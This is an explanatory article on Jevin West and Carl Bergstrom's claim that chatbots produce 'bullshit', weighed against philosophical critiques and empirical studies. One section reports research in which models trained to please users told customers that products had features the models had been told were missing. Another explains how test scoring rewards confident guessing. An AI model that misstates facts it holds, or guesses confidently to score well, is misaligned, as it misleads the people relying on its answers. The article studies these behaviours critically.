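# Jevin West on chatbots, hallucination and bullshit

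## Who Jevin West is and where he has spoken about chatbots

Jevin West is an information scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle. He studies how science works as a social activity and how false information spreads. He has also publicly criticized chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His central claim is that chatbots produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true. He and Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university, call such output "bullshit", which they define as communication meant to appear authoritative or persuasive, without regard to its truth or logical consistency.

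West and Bergstrom have taught and done research together for two decades, and they co-wrote the free online course that gives the fullest version of the argument. West has also spoken alone and published with other people, and Bergstrom has written about chatbots without him. These statements sometimes differ in emphasis, so it matters who made each one.

### Career before ChatGPT

West's early research was about science itself. Metascience 2019's *Jevin West*, a speaker biography from a conference on research about research, lists work on where scientific disciplines come from, the social and economic biases that drive them, and how the publication system affects the health of science. He had spent part of his postdoctoral years, 2011 to 2012, at IceLab, a research group at Umeå University in Sweden. By March 2025, according to Umeå University's *Jevin West* (2025), he was a professor and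 associate dean for research in the University of Washington's Information School and was also studying how generative AI affects public discussion.

In 2014 West and Bergstrom began talking about how people use data and statistics to mislead. Their conversations led to a one-credit class, "Calling Bullshit in the Age of Big Data", which first met on March 29, 2017. The University of Washington reported that all 160 places filled within a minute of registration opening. The syllabus covered statistical traps, causality, publication bias, predatory publishing and fake news. The two published a book, *Calling Bullshit*, in 2020. On the website of their later chatbot course, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, they write that the book has sold over 100,000 copies in English and that more than 130 universities teach the class.

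The class is based on the idea that nobody needs technical training to question a number. Bergstrom and West applied that idea to chatbots, where it is harder to defend because some disputes depend on technical steps in how developers build the systems.

Their first well-known project on machine-made content came before ChatGPT. In 2019 they launched whichfaceisreal.com, a game that shows a photograph of a real person next to a portrait generated by a program called StyleGAN and asks the player to pick the real one. By their count, people have played it tens of millions of times.

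West also co-founded the Center for an Informed Public, a University of Washington group that studies misinformation. ThinkND's *Ryan Calo* names the other founders as Calo, a law professor, and Chris Coward, Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird. West was the center's first director, according to the UW Information School. His first comments on chatbots reflect this background, since he spoke as someone worried about scams, propaganda and overworked fact-checkers rather than as someone who builds language models.

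### What he has said since November 2022, and with whom

ChatGPT came out in the middle of an autumn term, and Bergstrom and West immediately made it a focus of their class. In 2023 West wrote an opinion piece in The Seattle Times about Galactica, a model that Meta had trained on scientific text. He described how Galactica garbled Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting bullshit takes about ten times the effort of producing it. The UW Information School's *In UW public lecture, Jevin West discusses power and pitfalls of generative AI* mentioned the piece as his in late October of that year.

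Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, wrote the essay that did the most to replace "hallucination", the usual technical term for false or invented output, with "bullshit". Undark published it as *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* on April 6, 2023. West did not write the essay, so it would be wrong to quote it as his words, but he later took the same position. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, the instructor guide to West and Bergstrom's course, the two call "hallucination" a misnomer and write that they have argued as much.

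In an interview that spring with the Seattle-area public radio station KNKX (*Sorting real from fake in a world where AI can create new content*, May 24), West said of generative AI models that "they're basically B.S.-ers at scale". His concerns included easier work for scammers, floods of fake public comments on government policy, and authoritarian governments shifting opinion more cheaply than before. He granted that people already produce plenty of garbage. He hoped that watermarks, hidden marks that identify machine-made images and text, would help, and he wanted people in government who understand the technology so that companies would not be left to handle it alone.

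On October 27, 2023, West gave a public lecture at Town Hall Seattle. In the abstract, *Generative Misinformation*, he suggested that AI might make the years before 2023 look like "the good old days" of fighting misinformation. The talk was more positive than the abstract. According to the UW Information School, he asked the audience to be amazed by the technology, then scared, then critical, and finally practical, since it was here to stay. He also said that language models are distributions of word forms and "not models of knowledge".

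West made the same claim at the start of a contribution he wrote that December with Bergstrom and the linguist Emily Bender. It was part of *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), for which Binz, Alaniz and colleagues invited four groups of researchers to debate one another. Bender, Bergstrom and West were the most hostile of the four groups. They thought language models were unlikely to outperform other tools in most scientific work, and they insisted that scientists must not treat the models as if they were people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the debate in 2025.

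West and Calo were among the speakers on a January 2024 panel at Seattle's Rainier Club that was more about deepfakes (fake recordings and images of real people) than about chatbots. According to GeekWire's *The impact of AI and deepfakes on politics is worrying misinformation researchers*, West predicted that deepfakes would get better and harder to detect. He was most concerned about falling trust in public institutions, but he was still hopeful about watermarking.

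Bergstrom and West (2025) released *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a free online course, in February 2025. It has 18 lessons, each of which takes five to ten minutes and is built around one principle. Bergstrom, posting on Mastodon as ct_bergstrom, said they had spent eight months on it and that every first-year college student needs to take it. It is a humanities course with no technical prerequisites, and it spends more time on when and why to use a chatbot (and why not to) than on how. Both men signed the whole course, so nothing in it can be attributed to West alone.

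They call the course, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a living document, and they keep a public *Changelog* of claims they have backed off and material they have added. In September 2025, for example, they conceded that language models can pass the Turing test, at least in five-minute sessions with non-expert judges. In that test, a person chats by text and has to tell machine from human. The latest entry is dated September 15, 2026.

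In May 2025 West published on chatbots with two researchers at the University of Sydney, and without Bergstrom. *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) reviewed research suggesting that recent models match or outdo people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, though without any real empathy or social understanding. A companion essay for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025), said that calls to avoid anthropomorphising the models "will fall flat" because the models do display human-like qualities. West had signed such a call eighteen months earlier. The two positions are compatible if one reads the earlier call as advice to scientists choosing a tool and the essay as a forecast about the public, but the essay still takes the machines' abilities much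 more seriously.

West was also a guest on the podcast *Intelligent Machines* in September 2025. In 2026 Bergstrom presented the course without him at least twice, at the University of Idaho on April 13 (Bergstrom, in *Modern Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines*) and in Copenhagen (Bergstrom, in *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*). The course as the two men have revised it is probably the best guide to West's views that year.

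### How developers make a chatbot

ChatGPT and its rivals are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of the course, Bergstrom and West explain this by asking the reader to finish a sentence about two animals that have eaten their fill of grass: "the horse and the cow returned home to the" ___. Most people answer "barn", and so does ChatGPT.

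The model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) "Barn" would get a high probability here, "stable" a lower one, and "parliament" almost none. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. The choice of token is normally partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

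The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model real text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. According to Bergstrom and West, a 2017 design called the transformer, the mass of text on the internet, and enough computing power made this possible.

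West's argument starts from the fact that nothing in this first stage scores a sentence for truth. True statements are often probable because people write them down a lot. But a common error can be probable too, and so can a sentence that nobody ever wrote but that merely resembles a true one.

A model with only this training does not yet work well as a chatbot. When asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers therefore add a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This trains the chatbot to answer questions and hold a conversation.

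Bergstrom and West describe this stage as teaching machines what people want to hear. They warn that because people like agreement and praise, the training pushes models towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

### How far the "autocomplete" comparison holds

Bergstrom and West write that large language models are fundamentally "autocomplete systems", like the one that suggests words on a phone but vastly more powerful. This is an accurate account of how the models generate text, including the leading chatbots of 2026, which still produce their answers token by token. It also helps explain why a chatbot's errors read just as smoothly as its correct answers, which puzzles new users, since the same process produces both. The comparison also undoes some of the effect of the chat window, which they call "a marketing masterstroke" because it presents text prediction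 as conversation.

It describes the aim of the training less well. According to the lesson, the model predicts which words would have followed the question if it had been in the training data. That is true after the first stage, but RLHF then shifts the probabilities towards answers that people rated highly, which can be quite different from what would usually follow on the internet.

In the 2023 debate, Binz and colleagues, a group led by the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz, replied to Bender, Bergstrom and West that the phrase "models of word form distributions" leaves out RLHF and instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses), without which the output is "rather uninspiring". The reply seems right as a correction to the description, but it does less to answer the worry about truth, since people can prefer a wrong answer. According to the changelog, Bergstrom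 and West added their passage on RLHF to the first lesson only on April 18, 2026, more than two years after the exchange and fourteen months after the course came out.

The comparison with a phone's autocomplete also leaves out tools, which autocomplete doesn't have. In December 2023 Binz and colleagues could cite multiplying two four-digit numbers as a task that even the most capable models failed. A chatbot of 2026 can write a line of code for that, have a computer run it, and get the exact product. Web search works similarly. The model generates a query, the search software adds the pages it finds to the text, and the model continues from there. It is still predicting the next token, but the text now contains documents and results that were never in its training data. Bergstrom and West added a paragraph on web search in March 2025, objecting that answers that draw on it still contain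 fabrications.

The authors have had the most trouble with the topic of reasoning. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain of thought, and can use those steps to break up a problem or catch a mistake. The course at first stated flatly that LLMs do not engage in logical reasoning. Readers objected, and on February 13, 2025, within two weeks of the course's release, the authors withdrew the sentence, writing that this was not a hill they were eager to die on. The lesson now states that LLMs "don't reason the way that people do", which is much easier to defend. But the retraction is incomplete, because the principle at the end of the lesson still warns readers against thinking that LLMs are "capable of logical reasoning".

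In July 2025 they added a different objection, that the steps a chatbot displays do not accurately describe what the machine is doing, and they cited the AI company Anthropic's admission of this. That is a good reason not to treat the displayed steps as an explanation, but it does not show that working in steps fails to improve the answers. Working in steps plainly improves answers to hard problems.

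Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and they reward the model for correct answers. This matters for West's argument because the training on those problems, at least, takes account of whether an answer is right, which the autocomplete comparison leaves out.

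## The argument that chatbots bullshit rather than hallucinate

In *The Nature of Bullshit*, the second lesson of their joint course, Bergstrom and West attribute the power of language models to "a superhuman ability to bullshit", which they consider both the models' greatest strength and their biggest threat. They define bullshit as material "intended" to sound authoritative or to persuade, whether or not it is true or logical. Charts and videos can qualify as well as sentences.

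### Lies, errors and bullshit

The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On bullshit*. Frankfurt pointed out that a liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he must think he knows it in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides from his audience that he doesn't care whether it is true. Frankfurt thought this made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies.

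Bullshit is also different from an honest mistake. Someone who misreads a timetable and tells you the wrong departure time was trying to get it right. Frankfurt's own example is about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who visited his friend Fania Pascal after she had her tonsils out. When she said she felt like a dog that had been run over, he replied, disgusted, that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt allows that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but if he was serious, his complaint was that she wasn't trying to be accurate, which is worse than getting something wrong.

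Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which is fake because of how someone made it, even if it is a perfect copy. So a chatbot's correct answers do not by themselves refute West. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their argument in Scientific American, they write that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

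"Hallucination" describes a chatbot's output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods that a model produces with too much confidence. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.) Other researchers use it for output that has no basis in the training text or the user's request. A lucky guess would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense but not a hallucination, because one can find a hallucination under either definition by checking the answer, whereas finding bullshit requires knowing something about how the model produced the answer.

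### The argument and its target

Bergstrom and West do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build language models to produce plausible text.
2. A model has no ground truth, meaning no independent hold on the facts against which it could check a sentence.
3. The chatbot presents its text in an authoritative tone.
4. So a false answer is not a malfunction. The machine produced it in the same way as it produces true ones.

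All of these points appear in the joint lesson, but West had already made the one about ground truth on his own in his October 2023 lecture. The UW Information School reported that he told the audience that language models "are not models of knowledge". In the lesson, Bergstrom and West go further, writing that the models have no underlying model of physics and no rules of logic, and that the words they produce do not refer to things in the world.

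The argument includes two objections to the word "hallucination". One is that a person who hallucinates has a false perception, and language models don't perceive anything. The other is that hallucination is a pathology, a sign that a system isn't working properly, while a chatbot that makes something up is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to "guess, and sound confident while doing it". In their instructor guide, Bergstrom and West object that the word both humanizes the machines and excuses them. In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that treating the program as an agent also shifts blame away from its programmers and users.

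The complaint about perception seems weak to careful readers of the technical literature, since Kalai and colleagues state at the outset that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. "Bullshit" has much the same problem. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, class it with "hallucination" and "confabulation" as a mental metaphor, a term borrowed from talk about human minds. The complaint about malfunction is stronger. "Hallucination" suggests a temporary fault in an otherwise sound machine, and a user who thinks that way may wait for signs of the fault, which often don't appear.

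### Whose intention counts

Bergstrom and West's definition contains the word "intended", but it is not obvious whose intention this is. Their lesson suggests it is the designers'. Bergstrom had already taken that view in his 2023 essay with Ogbunu. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Bergstrom and Ogbunu defined a language model's bullshit by what its designers intend because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

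But the designers presumably want true answers. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in a college newspaper, raises and rejects the objection that models that didn't reliably give true answers would not support an industry worth trillions of dollars. This is a serious objection to any claim that the companies don't care about truth. West's side can reply that what developers want differs from what their training rewards. That is reasonable, but it places the disregard for truth in the training process rather than in anyone's intentions, and the definition doesn't quite describe that.

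Hicks, Humphries and Slater try to avoid the problem by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue in Scientific American that ChatGPT cannot care about truth because it cannot care about anything, and that if it intends anything, it intends to produce convincing humanlike text. They conclude that it is at least a soft bullshitter, whether or not it has a mind.

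Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, objects that defining bullshit as indifference to truth is too broad, because the wind doesn't care about truth either. She adds that stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not greeted anyone. If language models have no intentions, it is doubtful that they say things at all, and something that says nothing can't be indifferent to whether what it says is true. She therefore drops mental states from the definition. On her account, a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not first assessed for truth.

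Fisher argues that a model bullshits when it freely generates the next word, but not when software checks the answer before the user sees it, or when the system looks the answer up in an outside source and passes it on. In those cases it isn't bullshitting even if the answer is false or the source is bad, just as a person who repeats a falsehood from a bad newspaper isn't. She asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had never heard of. In October 2023 it described the incident, including a garden party and a good-natured smile. In November it answered that there was no record of such an event, although other users could still get the false story.

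Fisher's version is probably the best repair of West's argument, because it replaces a question about minds with one about procedures, which engineers can answer. It also means that a chatbot can be bullshitting in one answer and not in the next. Chatbots with web search are a hard case, though. Fisher exempts retrieval, where the system takes statements from a source rather than generating them freely. But these chatbots usually write a fresh summary of what they find, and nothing guarantees that anyone or anything has checked the summary against the pages.

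David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) would rather judge a chatbot's answers than the process that produces them. Wyatt gives their reasons in *Output first*, a set of slides for a philosophy talk. Developers tune some models for correctness, so it is misleading to call those models wholly indifferent to truth. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is contentious whether a model could care at all. And on Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account, every output is bullshit, including the useful ones. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot's list of five nonexistent philosophy articles, which most people would call bullshit, with a chatbot's critique that finds real flaws in a draft paper, which most people wouldn't.

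Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims. This gets the two cases right but loses Frankfurt's distinctions, since a careful expert's honest mistake may not advance the inquiry either, and would then count as bullshit. The definition may also be hard to apply. When Liang and colleagues asked people to spot particular kinds of bullshit in chatbot answers, such as empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, agreement was poor, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

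West needs a claim about how chatbots produce their answers. If "chatbots bullshit" meant only that some of their answers are worthless, nobody would dispute it, and it would give users no reason to check the answers that look fine.

### Whether the models are indifferent to truth

The best support for the claim that false answers are normal operation comes from people who use the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make errors after the first stage of training even if its training text contains no errors at all. Their proof links writing to an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. They then show that

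error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share those statements have in real text. They argue that this gap is small after the first stage of training.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. Other people's birthdays don't help the model work it out, so it can't sort right dates from wrong ones much better than a coin toss, and its sorting error is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Twice the sorting error is close to one, so nearly every date the model produces will be wrong. A related result covers facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text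 appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right. They propose changing the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

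In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. A test that gives no credit for declining to answer puts a chatbot in the same position.

The evidence supports West's conclusion but changes the explanation. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that next-word prediction is to blame, noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their proof applies to any model that developers fit to the distribution of language. They also note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind. Bergstrom and West are right that a chatbot is not malfunctioning when it invents a date. It is less accurate to say that its designers built it to guess and sound confident, because much of that behavior seems to be a side effect of how they score its answers. Developers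 could also change the authoritative tone.

The claim that the models "don't know the truth" has held up worse. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, helped predict whether the answer was accurate and how uncertain the model was. The models therefore hold some information about accuracy as well as about which words are likely to come next, though this isn't knowledge in the human sense.

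Liang and colleagues tested what happens to such signals when developers train a model to please users. They compared versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with and without RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The models played shopping assistants for a customer who wanted some feature. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked it, or left the matter open, and then recorded what the model told the customer.

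| What the model had been told | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The figures are for Llama-3-8b. Liang and colleagues also estimated what each model "believed" by giving it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of its answer. The model's beliefs had not become much more confused, but it had mostly stopped reporting them. To measure this, the group proposes a "Bullshit Index", equal to 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. A model scores near 0 if it reliably reports its beliefs, and also if it reliably reports the opposite, since a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. A score near 1 means that the model's claims are almost uncorrelated with its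 beliefs.

This result both complicates and supports Bergstrom and West's argument. They argue that chatbots bullshit because they have no truth to go by. The shopping assistants had the facts and ignored them, which is closer to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. The versions without this training bullshitted much less, which suggests that the problem comes partly from what developers reward and not just from text prediction. The percentages are not a forecast for commercial chatbots, because these were small, older models and the researchers trained them to satisfy customers immediately.

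*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the strongest version of the general charge against RLHF, that the training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that nothing in it pushes towards truth. This goes too far, because a rater who knows the answer can mark a false one down, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the more careful claim that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. On that view, RLHF discourages models from admitting doubt but can still reward true answers over false ones.

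Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, thinks it is a mistake to call chatbots indifferent to the truth. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the correct one. He adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. Nobody calls an actor's rehearsal bullshit, although the actor is also indifferent to whether the lines are true.

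The compass comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a chatbot's true statements are accidents, but it works only for subjects that people have written about a lot and mostly correctly. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. In its own results, models treated nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. So the compass fails on obscure subjects, where users are least able to notice. The actor is not a close parallel either, because a theater audience knows it is watching a play, while someone who asks a chatbot a factual question expects a factual answer.

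### Logical reasoning and the mathematics of 2026

The first lesson of the course still carries the warning by Bergstrom and West against thinking that language models are "capable of logical reasoning".

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), Andreas Maier described an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on November 24. It concerns how fast the work of multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, grows as the tables get bigger. Much of computing depends on this operation. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The proof establishes that the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI had published a method that fast in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper adds that no method can do better,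 and the exponent is formalized in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

This refutes the warning in the first lesson. The system produced a long chain of valid inferences to a new result, which is logical reasoning by any ordinary standard, whether or not the system understands matrices. The result is also hard to explain as repetition of the training text, because many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, and a system that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer. Lean doesn't account for the achievement either, because a proof checker has to be given a proof. The second lesson's statement that language models have "no rules of logic" is also wrong, at least as a claim about what they can do. In their instructor guide, Bergstrom and West call it inevitable that new systems will prove some of what they wrote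 in early 2025 incorrect within a year or two.

Their more modest claim, that language models don't reason the way people do, still stands, because a valid proof doesn't show how the system found it. So does the point that a confident tone is no evidence of truth. A wrong proof can read as smoothly as a right one, which is why a checker like Lean is useful. On Fisher's definition, a checked proof isn't bullshit, because the checker assessed it before anyone had to rely on it. There is no such checker for questions about a person's birthday or a drug's side effects. The system can look for a source, but it then has to pick a good one and report it correctly, and a model that can prove a theorem may still get that wrong.

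## Invented facts and citations, and the cost of correcting them

In his October 2023 lecture, West described asking Meta's Galactica about Brandolini's law, which is named after a computer programmer. According to the UW Information School, Galactica called it a theory in economics about the efficiency of small economic units and credited it to a University of Padua professor named Gianni Brandolini. West marked every part as untrue and said the chatbot "was bullshitting the bullshit principle".

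The parts do fit together, though, because an Italian surname makes an Italian first name and an Italian university more likely, and many laws in economics are named after people. The answer would probably fool anyone who had never heard of the law.

### Four examples from the course

Bergstrom and West's joint course has more examples, and those with dates are from the winter of 2024–25. They chose these answers for being wrong, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

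In *Blue Links Matter*, the ninth lesson, Bergstrom and West describe asking Google on December 27, 2024, how many US presidents had graduated from the University of Washington. The AI Overview, a summary that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results, named George Washington, Thomas Jefferson, James Monroe and John Tyler. None of the four went there, and three died before the university existed.

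The authors treat this as something the model made up, but Gemini may have misread a source instead. One page in their own picture of ordinary search results names the same four presidents as holding degrees from a single college, apparently William & Mary in Virginia. If Gemini drew on a page like that, it attached a real list to the wrong university, and web search doesn't prevent that kind of error.

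On January 4, 2025, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, three times in a row who wrote "a national prayer for peace". It named the Anglican dean William Inge, then the poet Maya Angelou, then the pastor Jonathan Cahn. When it named Angelou, it also gave an occasion, the National Day of Prayer in 1995.

A day earlier they had asked Google whether Ed Sheeran has a song called "The Crow". The answer was yes with quotation marks around the title and no without them. They repeated both searches and got the same answers every time.

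The fourth example is undated and comes from the instructor guide. Bergstrom and West asked GPT-4o for leftist critiques of western civilization, and it attributed a quotation about neoliberalism to Noam Chomsky, who never said it.

### Random choice among likely words

Bergstrom and West say the chatbot named three different authors for the prayer because chatbots pick their words with some randomness. Developers add this randomness because a model that always picks the most likely next word writes stilted prose and gets stuck in loops.

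Suppose a model gives three names probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The chance that three runs all produce the same name is

0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. The chance of three different names, which is what Bergstrom and West got, is 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21. (Real names usually take several tokens, so this is a simplification.)

Randomness explains the inconsistency well, but it doesn't explain the falsehood. Without it, the model in this illustration would give the 0.40 name every time, even if that name were wrong. Randomness also matters much less for well-known facts. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 will repeat it in all three runs 97% of the time. Bergstrom and West compare ChatGPT to an enchanted encyclopedia that changes whenever someone looks up a topic, which is a fair comparison for obscure questions but misleading for easy ones.

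A user can treat different answers to the same question as a warning that no single answer is clearly the most probable for the model. Getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since Google's wrong answer about Ed Sheeran was the same on every try.

### A claim and its opposite

Since the Sheeran answers didn't vary from run to run, Bergstrom and West need another explanation for them. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Similar texts tend to be close together. A sentence crediting Sheeran with the song and a sentence denying that he has a credit share a subject and nearly all their words, so their points may almost coincide, even though a person thinks of them as opposites. Bergstrom and West admit that this is slightly simplified.

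It might explain why a tiny change in a question can reverse the answer. But two points that are close together can still be easy to tell apart if the model's later calculations depend heavily on the direction in which they differ. The two searches also differed by quotation marks, not by a negation. Quotation marks tell Google to look for an exact phrase, so Gemini may have been summarizing different pages.

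There is also evidence that models can separate true claims from false ones when asked to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and in some conversations the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. The instruction probably wouldn't have worked if the model could barely distinguish a claim from its denial.

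### The 37% to 94% figure

In the ninth lesson, Bergstrom and West also write that one study found commercial chatbots citing incorrect or non-existent sources between 37% (Perplexity) and 94% (Grok) of the time. The numbers match those in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which describes tests that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025.

The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and pasted an excerpt from each article into eight chatbots with web search, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded whether it had found the right article, publisher and address. Together, the chatbots answered over 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

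The percentages in the course are right, but its description is too broad. The researchers gave the chatbots a passage and asked where it came from, rather than asking ordinary questions and checking the sources that came with the answers. They chose excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the source among its first three results, which makes this a fair test of a search tool, but its results are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot's citation is bad when someone asks about, say, mortgage rates. The researchers warned that they ran each query only once and that their findings don't extend to all models. The 94% figure is for a beta version of Grok 3 that is now nearly two years old.

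In the same tests, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, which is better evidence for the lesson's word "non-existent." The study also supports the broader complaint about tone. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signaled doubt only 15 times, and never declined to answer.

### How often chatbots got voting rules wrong in 2026

A more recent test used questions that people really ask about the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported interim results from Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit Gardner founded. Researchers collected 151,872 answers from seven AI tools about 63 close races, using prompts taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The accuracy figures come from a sample of the October answers.

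In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was outdated or wrong, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

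These rates include outdated deadlines as well as invented ones, so they cover more than West's kind of example, though the difference matters little to the voter. People do ask such questions. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day.

The voting test gives West's warning recent support on a subject where official answers exist and a good search tool should find them. The 13.9% and the Tow Center's 60% don't show that chatbots have become four times as reliable, because the tasks were so different.

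### Fabricated citations in published research

In 2023 researchers had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics and then looked for the 636 works it cited. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its citations, and the newer GPT-4 had made up 18%. It is less clear whether later models improved on this. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, describes a later experiment in which GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references on mental health. The two experiments covered different subjects, and developers have since replaced all three models.

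These are error rates per answer. The number of fabricated citations in the scientific literature also depends on how many references researchers take from chatbots and how many of the fabricated ones they catch, so it can rise even as the models improve. If chatbots supply 1,000 references and invent 20% of them, 200 are fake. If use then grows tenfold while the error rate falls to 5%, 500 are fake.

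The number of fabricated citations is certainly rising. *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues, checked open-access biomedical papers that entered the PubMed Central archive between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. The 2.5 million papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier. Software compared each of these with the record its identifier pointed to, and a language model filtered out differences that were only in formatting. The team then searched four databases for the references that still didn't match, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them.

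They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000, but the trend is steep:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

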